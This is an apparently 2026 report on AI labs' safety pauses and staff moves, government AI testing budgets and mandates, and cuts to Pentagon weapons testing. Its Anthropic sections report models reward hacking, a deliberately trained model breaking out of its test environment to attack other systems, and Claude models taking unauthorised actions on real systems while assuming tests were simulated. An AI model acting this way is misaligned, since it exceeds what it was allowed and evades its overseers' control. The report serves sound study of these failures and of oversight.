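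By spring, the company was producing environments faster than it could check them. Automated monitors flagged suspicious ones, but a person had to judge each flag. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 environments are faulty, and the monitor catches 90 of them but also flags 90 of the 900 sound ones. Reviewers then have 180 flags to check, half of them false alarms. At two hours each, that takes one person nine weeks, or 18 if the company doubles its output. A hurried reviewer who dismisses a flag will be right half the time. Anthropic found that its reviewers had dismissed some correct flags as false alarms, so faulty environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

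The freeze lasted about a month. Staff who would have built new environments instead tested and repaired old ones, while the monitoring teams rebuilt the underlying software. They flagged over 10 percent of the environments in production for problems ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks, and reinstated each one only once it was fixed.

Anthropic also deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that were open to cheating, to test the effects. In simulations, the model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems to score well. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less.

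This is good evidence that faulty environments can be dangerous, but weaker evidence of what the freeze achieved. The researchers chose the 80 environments because they were faulty, but only a little over a tenth of the real mix was. Nobody has compared models trained on that mix with and without the repairs. Anthropic says only that it suspects its investment "may have prevented more severe alignment incidents".

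### The summer's incidents and the pauses that followed

OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face breach in July prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On July 30, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. An outside organisation's test environment had given the models internet access by mistake. On August 4, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of the institute's tests.

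The April effort had missed this weakness. Anthropic wrote that it had overlooked evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". For most tests, it had checked only a sample of the records afterwards. The company had put its engineers where it expected an attack, but the trouble came from models it had given to testers with the usual cybersecurity safeguards deliberately switched off.

On August 18, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* (Hürriyet Daily News) reports that the company's largest planned run remained on hold while smaller runs and tests continued. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) describes the company as also shifting resources toward safety, which is consistent with the compute its new monitoring system uses.

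OpenAI's two-week pause in frontier model training was largely over when the public heard about it. *OpenAI又宣布“暂缓前沿模型训练”？* (2026), by the Chinese news agency 财联社, notes that OpenAI had said on August 7 it would suspend any work on its Astra model that didn't meet stricter security controls. The agency concludes that the pause must have started at least two weeks before the announcement. The Chinese business reporter 刘 (2026) writes in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* that some of the work had already resumed. Altman still expected to release new models soon, and said the pause would affect later ones.

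Anthropic seemed at first to take the opposite view. On August 14, four days before OpenAI's announcement, it published a 186-page report in which it argued that it didn't need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed its safeguards, as Axios reported. On August 31, it disclosed that after the incidents it had paused higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for unreleased models for several weeks. Given those dates, the pause was probably under way when the report came out, though a reader of the report would not have guessed that any training had stopped. The two positions are compatible, because stopping some environments is much less than stopping a model.

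Anthropic also paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. Anthropic told Mills and Sabin that the training pauses gave it time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen the barriers around its test environments (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). Most of the training had resumed by the end of August. Stopping the tests had a downside for safety, since evaluators learned nothing new about what those models could do in a cyberattack until the tests restarted.

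### The delay announced in November

Three months later, Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next generation of models from November to January. It intends to use the time to better protect the new model's weights and improve its alignment, and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that no particular incident prompted the decision.

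Anthropic also held back releases, but that decision was separate from the six weeks, which some coverage, including *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026), describes as a release delay. The company paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which pushed back some launches, and it limited its own staff's use of one model while it strengthened monitoring. It is also experimenting with waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on better models.

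The staff moves may matter more than the delay. Over the preceding months, Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff "indefinitely" to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mainly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference. The April engineers, by contrast, had gone back to their old jobs once they met the exit criteria. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models.

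The more than 100 people moving are about 2 percent of the 5,300 that Anthropic employed at the end of September, but the capability teams are losing a larger share of their staff because most of those 5,300 don't train models. If Olson was roughly right that all the safety staff at the large AI companies might fit on one aircraft, another 100 would be a substantial addition, though many of the people moving will do security work that she may not have counted.

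### What the slowdowns cost

| Decision | What stopped | For how long | What is known about the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | Training of Mythos Preview went back to an earlier point | Three days of training lost | No figure in money or compute |
| Anthropic, April | Changes to reinforcement-learning environments | About a month | No figure |
| Anthropic, April | Most new product features | Until teams met exit criteria, mostly by early summer | About 150 engineers' time, plus some researchers' |
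| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models for deployment | Two weeks | New monitoring uses about 20% of the compute that runs the monitored models |
| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Still on hold on August 18 | No figure |
| Anthropic, after the July incidents | Higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for unreleased models | Several weeks, with some still paused on August 31 | No figure |
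| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of the next generation of models | At least six weeks | More than 100 staff moving, and part of its lead over rivals |

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). A delay of that length would use up half of a three-month lead. Ortutay cites METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, six weeks now represents as much progress as twelve weeks did in 2025.

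That probably overstates what the lab would lose by postponing the run. Anthropic treats its compute as a single pool, so the chips meant for November could serve customers or run experiments instead. Researchers might also use the extra weeks to find a better training method, which would make the January model stronger than the November one would have been. In Gan's model, safety teams gain time only if capability research slows down, and postponing one big run slows it only partly. Moving 100 people out of the capability teams should slow it more reliably.

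Anthropic's accounts for the current quarter might eventually show some of the cost in lost sales, though it would be hard to separate the effect of the delayed launches from everything else that affected revenue. Changes in compute would be easier to measure, because Anthropic estimated safety's share of its research and development compute for one week in July and could do the same for a week in January. If the share is still about 6 percent, the people who moved have brought little compute with them.

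### When one safety project loses to another

Safety teams also compete with each other. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals with deadlines, contains an example. In April, the company began work on two "moonshot" security projects. One was a trial version of an extremely secure research environment, with systems cut off from outside networks. The other was a way to verify that a model's answers come from a particular set of weights, so that nobody can secretly replace or alter the model. The first phase was due on May 15.

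On May 5, ten days before the deadline, Anthropic postponed it to September 30. The company had decided to put the relevant resources into "leveling up across the board", a long list of more ordinary security improvements, and argued that faster progress on these would do more for safety. It had also come to doubt that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years.

That argument is reasonable, since an attacker will use the weakest entrance. But the delay used up time that the company may not have. Anthropic considers it plausible that by early 2027 its systems could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large research teams, and it expects to have completed significant moonshot projects by then. In October, it judged that it had broadly achieved the first phase. But the secure environment was only a prototype, and the company had put other priorities ahead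 of the project a second time, not concentrating on matching physical security "in favor of other work".

Outsiders know about the postponement only because Anthropic had published a date and kept a log of changes. OpenAI's compute pledge had no schedule, so outsiders would not have known about a similar postponement there.

The roadmap's other entries suggest that goals with a clear measure of success do better. Anthropic wanted an automated system that would outdo its paid outside testers at finding weaknesses in its biological-weapons classifiers. In the company's tests on eight questions and three generations of classifier, the system matched or beat the best human attempt in all 24 combinations. Anthropic recorded the goal as complete more than two months early.

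On the same day, October 19, Anthropic retired its alignment goal, which was to uphold the document that sets out how Claude should behave. It had met parts of the goal but had tested its own alignment arguments less extensively than it intended. It had also stopped one routine check of training data because the check found nothing that existing reviews had missed. The roadmap was left with five dated goals, two about policy and none specifically about alignment, so an alignment team asking for more chips can no longer cite a public deadline. This doesn't mean that fewer people worked on alignment, and six weeks later Anthropic announced that it was moving staff into that area.

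When Anthropic postponed the moonshots, it favoured work that produces results sooner. This may be because such work is easier to measure, as in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, or because the company thinks very powerful systems may arrive within a couple of years, so research that takes five years would come too late. The second reason is a good one if the forecast is right, but if it's wrong, Anthropic will need the slower research in 2030 and will have trained fewer people to do it.

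### Why the companies slowed down

Both companies had commercial reasons to look careful. When they disclosed their summer pauses, they were reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had signed a letter asking the US government to help build a way to slow frontier development. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause, so OpenAI may have given up less by pausing than it appeared to.

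Some people online suspected OpenAI of inventing a safety reason to pause a disappointing training run. 刘 notes that outsiders can hardly tell such an excuse from a real safety pause. Investors were already unhappy that OpenAI's revenue had grown by only 18 percent in a quarter, to $6.7 billion. Their unhappiness would have given the company a motive to find an excuse, but it also made a real pause harder for the company. Nobody has produced evidence that the run was going badly.

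Anthropic's motives are also mixed. It announced its November delay eleven days after its shares began trading, and they closed 15.9 percent higher on the day of the announcement, according to Ortutay. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes it as a $1 trillion company, so the rise was worth around $150 billion to its shareholders. Rumours of a breakthrough in breaking encryption had also spread over the weekend, so the delay may not have caused the whole increase, but shareholders clearly didn't punish the company for slowing down.

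The company was also trying to repair its reputation among people who worry about AI risk. More than 100 protesters had gathered at its headquarters on the day its shares began trading, and days earlier a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that it was not a safe AI lab. Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, acknowledges that a good reputation is valuable. He writes that many recruits joined because of some responsible practice, that rivals take an interest in the practice once they hear about it, and that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that Anthropic sometimes makes such sacrifices, but says that at other times it doesn't, and that sometimes it has no choice.

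The April reallocation is harder to explain as publicity. Anthropic seems to have fully described it only at the end of August, almost five months after it began, so the company got little public credit for most of that time. Anthropic had strong private reasons to act, because it had built a model valuable enough for others to want to steal.

A company can make a useful change for selfish reasons, but its motive affects how long the change is likely to last. Most of the reputational benefit of moving 100 people comes on the day of the announcement, but the capability teams have to work without them for as long as the move lasts. Rasmussen expected safety campaigns to work only while somebody kept up the pressure. The April effort partly fits that pattern, because most teams had returned to their old work weeks before the July disclosures showed what the effort had missed, and Anthropic then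 had to move people again. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit that works on AI standards, told Nolan that the industry needed predictable and verifiable pacing, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

### Did the resources buy enough safety?

Anthropic describes its results largely in terms of work done. According to Constantin, it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That is a lot of work, but the number doesn't show how serious the issues were or how many remain, so the systems could still have a major vulnerability.

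The summer's incidents are a better test, and an outside body, the UK's AI Security Institute, reported one of them. Anthropic blames poor operational security and two alignment problems: its models interpreted evidence to fit the assumption that a test was simulated, and they would take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. The company had described both problems in earlier system cards, and it suspects remaining flaws in its training environments contributed to the incidents. In August, it said it planned to work with METR on an independent review, which could test this explanation.

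So the company had not fixed two faults it already knew about. The spring's work may still have helped, since the incidents might have been worse without it. The incidents are also weak evidence of whether the 150 engineers made the weights harder to steal, because the models in the July 30 cases never had to break out of Anthropic's own systems. In a part of its roadmap dated February 2026, Anthropic judged its alignment tests and monitoring good enough to argue that the risk of catastrophic sabotage by its models was very low. The incidents don't refute that judgement, because none was a catastrophe, but they did expose a large gap in the monitoring.

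The newest transfers may have little time to take effect before the next generation of models. Anthropic currently plans to begin training that generation in January, a few weeks after some of the 100 transferred staff start their new jobs.

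## How have government AI testing bodies been funded?

Congress gave the US government's AI testing centre up to $10 million for 2026, the same amount the centre started with in 2024. Its British counterpart gets about eight times as much. The US centre's budget was not cut in 2026, but that year it lost two directors, much of its freedom to publish and the lead role in testing models for hacking ability.

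### Three names and the same $10 million

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and placed it inside NIST, the Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. The institute's first budget, in March 2024, was $10 million, according to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*. The institute's strategy that year covered risks to national security, public safety and individual rights.

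In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), complaining that people had used national security as cover for censorship and regulation. The head of an advocacy group, quoted in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed the focus on security flaws and model evaluation, and said lawmakers now had to give the centre enough resources and authority. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* describes President Trump's decision in September 2026 to call AI "Super Intelligence". After that decision, the centre was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

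Its present duties, listed in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, include unclassified tests for "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also compares American systems with foreign ones, looks for backdoors in adversaries' systems, and guards American technology against burdensome regulation by foreign governments. This last duty is closer to promoting the industry than to testing it, and the same small budget pays for both.

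| US fiscal year | Money for the centre | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $10 million | First budget |
| 2026 | Up to $10 million | Congress granted it |
| 2027 to 2032 | $20 million a year | A House committee approved a bill to authorise it |

The statement that accompanied the 2026 law, as quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce, Justice and Science Bill*, directs "no less than" $55 million to NIST's AI research and measurement but "up to" $10 million to the centre. The $10 million is a ceiling, so NIST could spend only $4 million on the centre and still comply. House members who asked for more money in *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026) described the $10 million as part of the $55 million.

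NIST as a whole received $1.847 billion, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Final FY26 CJS Minibus Summary*. By Federal Budget IQ's figures, that was $392 million, or about 27 percent, more than the year before, and $492 million more than the president had requested. But Congress left the centre's own funding unchanged.

The proposed increase is uncertain too. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, called $20 million a year "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million. He withdrew the amendment, saying that nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. He also withdrew an amendment to lift a cap on the number of technical experts it could hire. The committee's chairman supported a higher figure and promised to work on it later. Even if the bill passes,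 it would only authorise the spending, and Congress would still have to provide the money each year.

The centre has also been at risk of losing staff. Axios reported in February 2025 that NIST was preparing to dismiss as many as 500 recently hired staff, which especially threatened the institute because it was little more than a year old. At Anthropic's average personnel cost, $10 million a year would pay for about eight people. Government employees cost less, but at $250,000 each, 40 of them would use the whole sum, leaving nothing for compute or outside contractors.

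### Testing moves toward the security agencies

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that put agencies outside the Commerce Department in charge of testing models for hacking ability. It gave the Treasury, the electronic intelligence agency NSA and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to develop a classified testing process. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model. The agencies have to consult Commerce through NIST.

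The order's stated reason is that advanced AI raises national security issues that agencies need to handle together. This makes sense for hacking, because the NSA knows about attack methods and unpatched flaws that it can't share with a civilian agency. But Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, summarising *The Wall Street Journal*, reports that some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. The order sets up a testing process only for cyber abilities, so it doesn't take biological and chemical testing away from CAISI.

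The *Journal* also reported that White House officials, including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations. In Mowshowitz's *AI #172*, the newspaper's reporter traces the concern to the release of Mythos and other models that could carry out cyberattacks or might help someone create a biological weapon. Publishing does carry a risk, because a detailed report on what a model can do might help an attacker choose which one to use. Mowshowitz would keep the tests secret but publish the results. Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in government procurement, objected to withholding the results because they would still affect which AI products agencies buy, but companies and the public could no longer see them.

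Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, objected on grounds closer to the administration's own aims. His office's *CAISI Letter* (2026) argues that CAISI's public reports helped American leadership in AI by showing how Chinese models compared with American ones and where they had security flaws.

The halt was not complete. NIST's website has the centre's assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on June 16, a week after the *Journal*'s report. NIST's AI news list also has newer guidance from the centre on preparing for incidents during training and testing, and a draft on measuring "uplift", or how much AI increases what a person can do. If the restriction applies mainly to American models, the public can read about a Chinese competitor's weaknesses but not those of the models most Americans use.

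The new testing arrangements are also hard to examine. The administration finalised its voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had not released it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for key documents and reached an agreement with the government in September, but the administration later refused to hand them over (The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

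The centre had trouble keeping a director. One was fired in April after only days in the job. The next, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*).

In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a report by The Information. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) cites two unnamed former officials who said staff had been asked to report informally to the White House. Critics fear that political appointees could soften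 findings to suit the industry. Supporters think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money.

Both could be right. The people who would decide what the centre may publish would also be best placed to argue for its budget, so its staff would have a reason to avoid embarrassing them.

### Britain and the European Union

The British institute began with more money. In April 2023, the UK government announced £100 million for a taskforce to help the country build and adopt AI, as well as make it safe. Under its first chair, the investor Ian Hogarth, the taskforce concentrated on the risks of frontier models, and in November it became the AI Safety Institute. The government said then that it would keep the institute's annual funding at the taskforce's 2024–25 level for the rest of the decade, as long as the institute could show that it still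 needed the money.

That promise was more specific than OpenAI's compute pledge, because it fixed a yearly amount and an end date. But it also had a condition that a later government could use to cut the budget. The institute seems to have avoided a severe cut so far. ABC News describes the US centre's $10 million as about one-eighth of the British budget, which implies roughly $80 million a year, or around £60 million. If the original £100 million was meant to last two years, the institute now gets slightly more per year than the taskforce did, before adjusting for inflation.

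| UK body | Period | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Taskforce | Announced April 2023 | £100 million in total |
| AI Security Institute | 2026 | Roughly £60 million a year, implied by ABC News |

In February 2025, the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons development, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of technology, objected to dropping bias. The government also announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services at the same time. A government that wants a company's help with public services has a reason to stay on good terms with that company, which could make the work of the government's testers awkward.

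The European Union's AI Office is harder to compare, because testing is only part of its job. In 2024, the European Commission planned for the office to have about 140 staff in five units. One unit worked on AI safety and another on enforcing the AI Act, while others promoted AI research and its use, so the total overstates how many people test AI. Unlike the other two bodies, the office has legal power over developers. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand documents, evaluate general-purpose models and fine their developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

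### Testing budgets and promotion budgets

All three governments spend far more on promoting AI than on testing it. According to NIST's news list, the Commerce Department's semiconductor research office awarded $500 million to SandboxAQ, a company that works on AI and quantum technology. That would fund the testing centre for 50 years. Separately, NIST is paying MITRE, a nonprofit research organisation, to set up centres that promote AI in industry, with the stated goal of removing "barriers to American AI innovation".

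Britain plans to spend about $1.5 billion on domestic AI computing capacity by 2030, according to Mowshowitz, who considers that far too little. Spread evenly from mid-2026, that is about $330 million a year, roughly four times the institute's annual budget. The European Commission's InvestAI plan includes a €20 billion fund for very large computing centres, though the fund depends partly on private money.

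These ratios make governments seem to care less about testing than they do. The SandboxAQ award came from a semiconductor programme, so it may not be entirely for AI. Some public computing also supports testing, but dividing one budget by the other counts them as separate. Britain, for example, promised its institute priority use of the national AI research computers. When testing moves to the NSA, spending on it is hard to track because the agency's budget is largely secret. Total US spending on tests could therefore have risen in 2026 while the centre's budget stayed flat. The June order didn't guarantee an increase, because it makes the new work "subject to the availability of appropriations".

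Testing also needs far fewer chips than training. On Agents' Last Exam, a test built from real professional projects, Anthropic's Fable 5 cost about $15.70 per task, according to figures that Mowshowitz quotes. At that price, 10,000 attempts would cost $157,000, less than 2 percent of the US centre's budget. But models often do better with more computing time, and Noam Brown of OpenAI argues that safety frameworks should take this into account. If testers spent 100 times as much on each attempt, 10,000 attempts would cost $15.7 million, more than the centre receives in a year. A small budget is therefore enough for routine tests, but not for finding out what a determined user with a lot of compute could get a model to do.

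Access to models matters as much as chips but doesn't appear in any budget. If a lab provides a model before release, with its safeguards switched off and engineers available to answer questions, testers can learn things that they couldn't learn later with any amount of money. CAISI's 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI cover tests before and after release, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The British institute had access to Claude Mythos 5 when it reported the model's unauthorised actions in August.

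In the United States this access is voluntary, and the June order rules out using its framework to create a compulsory licence or permit. A lab that disliked the centre's findings could offer it less time with its next model or a more restricted version, which would weaken the testing even if the centre's budget stayed the same.

### Did changes of mandate matter more than money?

The US centre's budget was $10 million in both 2024 and 2026, before adjusting for inflation, so a budget cut can't explain why it stopped publishing some results or why the NSA now decides which models need special attention. It was still publishing evaluations on that budget in April 2026, including one of DeepSeek V4, a Chinese model. With $100 million a year, it could have tested more models more thoroughly, but under the June restrictions outsiders might still have learned no more about the American ones.

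The centre's funding and mandate affect each other. Obernolte withdrew his $100 million amendment because nobody could say what the centre would need, which is hard to work out while its duties keep changing. A larger and better-established body might also have been harder to push aside. According to ABC News, OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, so at least one of the companies it tests doesn't seem to want it weakened.

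The British evidence is less clear. The institute narrowed its focus when it was renamed in 2025, but it continued to work on alignment and test frontier models. In June 2026, Geoffrey Irving announced Sequent Research, a nonprofit that brings together former members of the institute's alignment team and researchers from elsewhere. He argued that AI labs invest too little in theory and that a single organisation could share the cost of automating research across many areas. He didn't blame the institute's budget or mandate. Even a well-funded public body can lose alignment researchers to nonprofits as well as to labs.

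Johnson reports that Dario Amodei has since proposed a law that would greatly expand the US centre's role, letting it determine when developers should pause training. To do that well, the centre would need to judge a lab's internal evidence without relying on the lab's interpretation. Its annual budget would pay for about two and a half days of safety compute at the rate Anthropic appears to have been using it in the summer of 2026.

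## What happened to weapons testing as military AI budgets grew?

In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's independent weapons-testing office to shrink from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30. The office had grown back to 45 by January 2026, but it now oversees about a third fewer weapons programmes and has removed its annual reports from its public website. Meanwhile, the Pentagon has asked for far more money and plans a new command for drones and robots.

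### What Congress created in 1983

Congress set up the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983, after the Senate voted 91 to 5 in favor. In a letter, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross trace the decision to scandals over the M16 rifle, which malfunctioned in the Vietnam War, and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun, which failed in tests (Office of Senator Warren, 2026).

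Operational testing means trying out a weapon in the field, under realistic combat conditions, with the kind of people who would use it in a war. A drone's developers might show that it recognises tanks on a clear day at a test range. In an operational test, ordinary soldiers would use the same drone to see whether it still works in smoke, with an enemy jamming its radio. Each military service has its own agency for such tests, separate from the developers, according to the first annual report of the Department of Defense's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). DOT&E sets policy for these tests, monitors them and reports the results to Congress.

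The law that governs the office, published by GovInfo, is meant to protect its director from the people who buy weapons. The president appoints the director with the Senate's consent and must give Congress the reasons for removing one. The director can take concerns directly to the defense secretary without anyone else's approval, see any record the job requires and send observers to any operational test. The director sends the annual report to the secretary and Congress at the same time. The president's budget must list the office's funding separately, and the law entitles the director to "sufficient professional staff".

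The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed 13 cases and concluded that DOT&E had made testing more realistic and more thorough. GAO said the office's effectiveness rested on its independence and its right to report directly to Congress. The review suggests that the services' own testing was incomplete, though 13 cases can't show how many faults would have reached troops without the office.

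### The order of May 2025

In the Department of Defense memo *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), Hegseth gave as his reason an internal review that had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" affecting the department's ability to deploy the best systems quickly. He limited the office to 30 civilians, including at most one senior executive, and 15 military staff. All its senior executives went on leave immediately, and its contractors had to stop work within a week. Hegseth expected to save more than $300 million a year.

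The memo doesn't give the number of staff before the cut, and later accounts differ. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) counts 126 authorised civilian posts, which makes the cut 76 percent. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that only 106 of those posts were filled. At the time, Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reported that a defence official put the staff at 94 and the cut at a little over half. The official's account makes the cut look smaller partly because it includes military staff, whose number was due to rise from 12 to 15.

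GAO also published a breakdown by unit. It covers only 89 of the 126 posts in May 2025, possibly because the other 37 were in units that the office then closed.

| Civilian posts | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
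| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The recovery was uneven, with cyber assessment regaining almost all its posts and land warfare only about a quarter. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the office closed two units, one of which handled strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies. AI usually counts as an emerging technology, so closing that unit may have mattered more for AI than the losses in the surviving units.

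Other parts of the Pentagon also lost staff, but a far smaller share. Defense One (2026) puts the department's net loss of civilians at just over 10 percent. DOT&E's authorised posts were still down 64 percent in January 2026.

Salaries could account for only a small part of the $300 million in savings. At $250,000 per employee, the 96 lost posts would have cost $24 million a year, or 8 percent of that figure. Most of the rest would have to come from contractors and the test programmes the office pays for. Warren and Norcross asked Hegseth which analysis produced the $300 million figure and who wrote it. The department had already told Warren that the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, was involved in the review.

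### Fewer programmes under oversight

DOT&E had between 237 and 266 programmes on its oversight list in each year from 2021 to 2024. In fiscal 2025, the list fell from 265 to 173. Some programmes left because they had finished testing, merged with others or been cancelled. The office removed others because it decided they no longer needed oversight. Warren and Norcross asked how much of the drop was due to the shortage of staff, and whether the services or defence companies had helped choose which programmes to remove.

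The list shrank by less than the staff did. Before the cut, the office had about two programmes for every authorised civilian post, and by early 2026 it had almost four. To get back to the old ratio with 45 posts, it would have to drop another 78 programmes. (These ratios include administrative staff, so the people who assess weapons have more programmes each.)

Those assessors, whom the Pentagon calls action officers, told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. Breaking Defense reported that they mentioned electronic warfare in particular. They also lost access to test data for about two months, because the Institute for Defense Analyses, the contractor that managed the data, had been told to stop work. GAO also found that the cut had streamlined some processes.

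Many new weapons are outside the office's oversight. The Pentagon can buy equipment through a fast route called the middle tier of acquisition, which skips some of the usual steps. In fiscal 2024, Congress gave DOT&E $10.6 million to oversee more of these programmes, but in February 2026 it was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110. The law that defines the office's duties doesn't mention the route. Action officers told GAO they worried that the services could use it to avoid operational and live-fire tests, in which testers shoot at a system, or with it, to see what survives. If the Pentagon buys its drones and AI quickly and in small batches, as it says it wants to, many will probably come through fast routes like this one.

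### The missing reports

By the end of July 2026, DOT&E had removed its annual reports from its public website. Readers now need a Defense Department identity card to see them, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). An official explained that foreign adversaries could use AI tools to build detailed profiles of American weaknesses from the reports.

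That worry is reasonable for future reports, because a language model can compare decades of documents in minutes, but it is a poor reason to remove old reports that adversaries have had years to download. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a nonprofit watchdog, found that the files were still on the department's website on August 17 and only the links were gone. POGO published its own copies.

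The law requires the director to send Congress an unclassified version of any classified report. In 2021, the office began to restrict some sensitive but unclassified information, and in 2022 Congress amended the law to require a version with no limits on sharing. The law does not require the office to put that version online, though Warren and Norcross argue that Congress always intended the public to have it. A congressional committee could presumably publish the next one itself. White House officials reportedly put similar pressure on the civilian testing centre.

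### How Congress responded

Congress objected to the cut through the defence policy law of December 2025. Counsel Stack's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* lists the changes in its notes. The defence secretary must now request enough money each year for the director to do the job. He may not close, merge, transfer or weaken seven test programmes, including the Cyber Assessment Program and the Joint Aircraft Survivability Program, until September 30, 2027. He may do so sooner if he sends Congress a plan and waits 30 days. If Hegseth expected much of his $300 million saving to come from those programmes, the law has delayed it.

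Congress also named three systems that the director's annual report must assess, including the command-and-control network for defending the United States against missiles. This requirement bears on a dispute about why DOT&E was cut. Albon (2025), in *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump’s Pentagon*, cites unnamed sources who said that DOT&E's plans to oversee the testing of Golden Dome, Trump's missile-defence project, helped trigger the cut. In his memo, Hegseth mentions only efficiency. If the sources are right, managers weakened an evaluator partly because of what it was about to evaluate, which is more serious than a badly judged saving.

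The law does not seem to have brought many people back. DOT&E had already recovered to 45 posts by September 2025, Defense News reports, and it still had 45 the month after the law passed. In a statement accompanying the 2026 spending law, Congress separately gave the office 60 days to report on how the reorganisation had affected testing. By May, Congress had received no report. In June, the office was still analysing whether its staff could handle its workload.

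At a Senate hearing on her nomination to lead the office, Amy Henninger would not promise to accept every request from Congress to put a programme on the oversight list, according to Defense-Aerospace's *Pentagon Restructures Testing Office and Oversight List, Prompting Questions Over XM7 Testing*. She said she would review all suggestions.

### More money, and a command for drones

The defence budget grew while the office shrank, although the figures that officials quote are a mixture of requests, permissions and proposals.

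| Fiscal year | National defence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | About $883 billion | Requested |
| 2026 | $890.6 billion | Authorised by law |
| 2027 | $1.5 trillion | Proposed by the Defense Department |
| 2027 | $1.15 trillion | In a Senate committee's bill |

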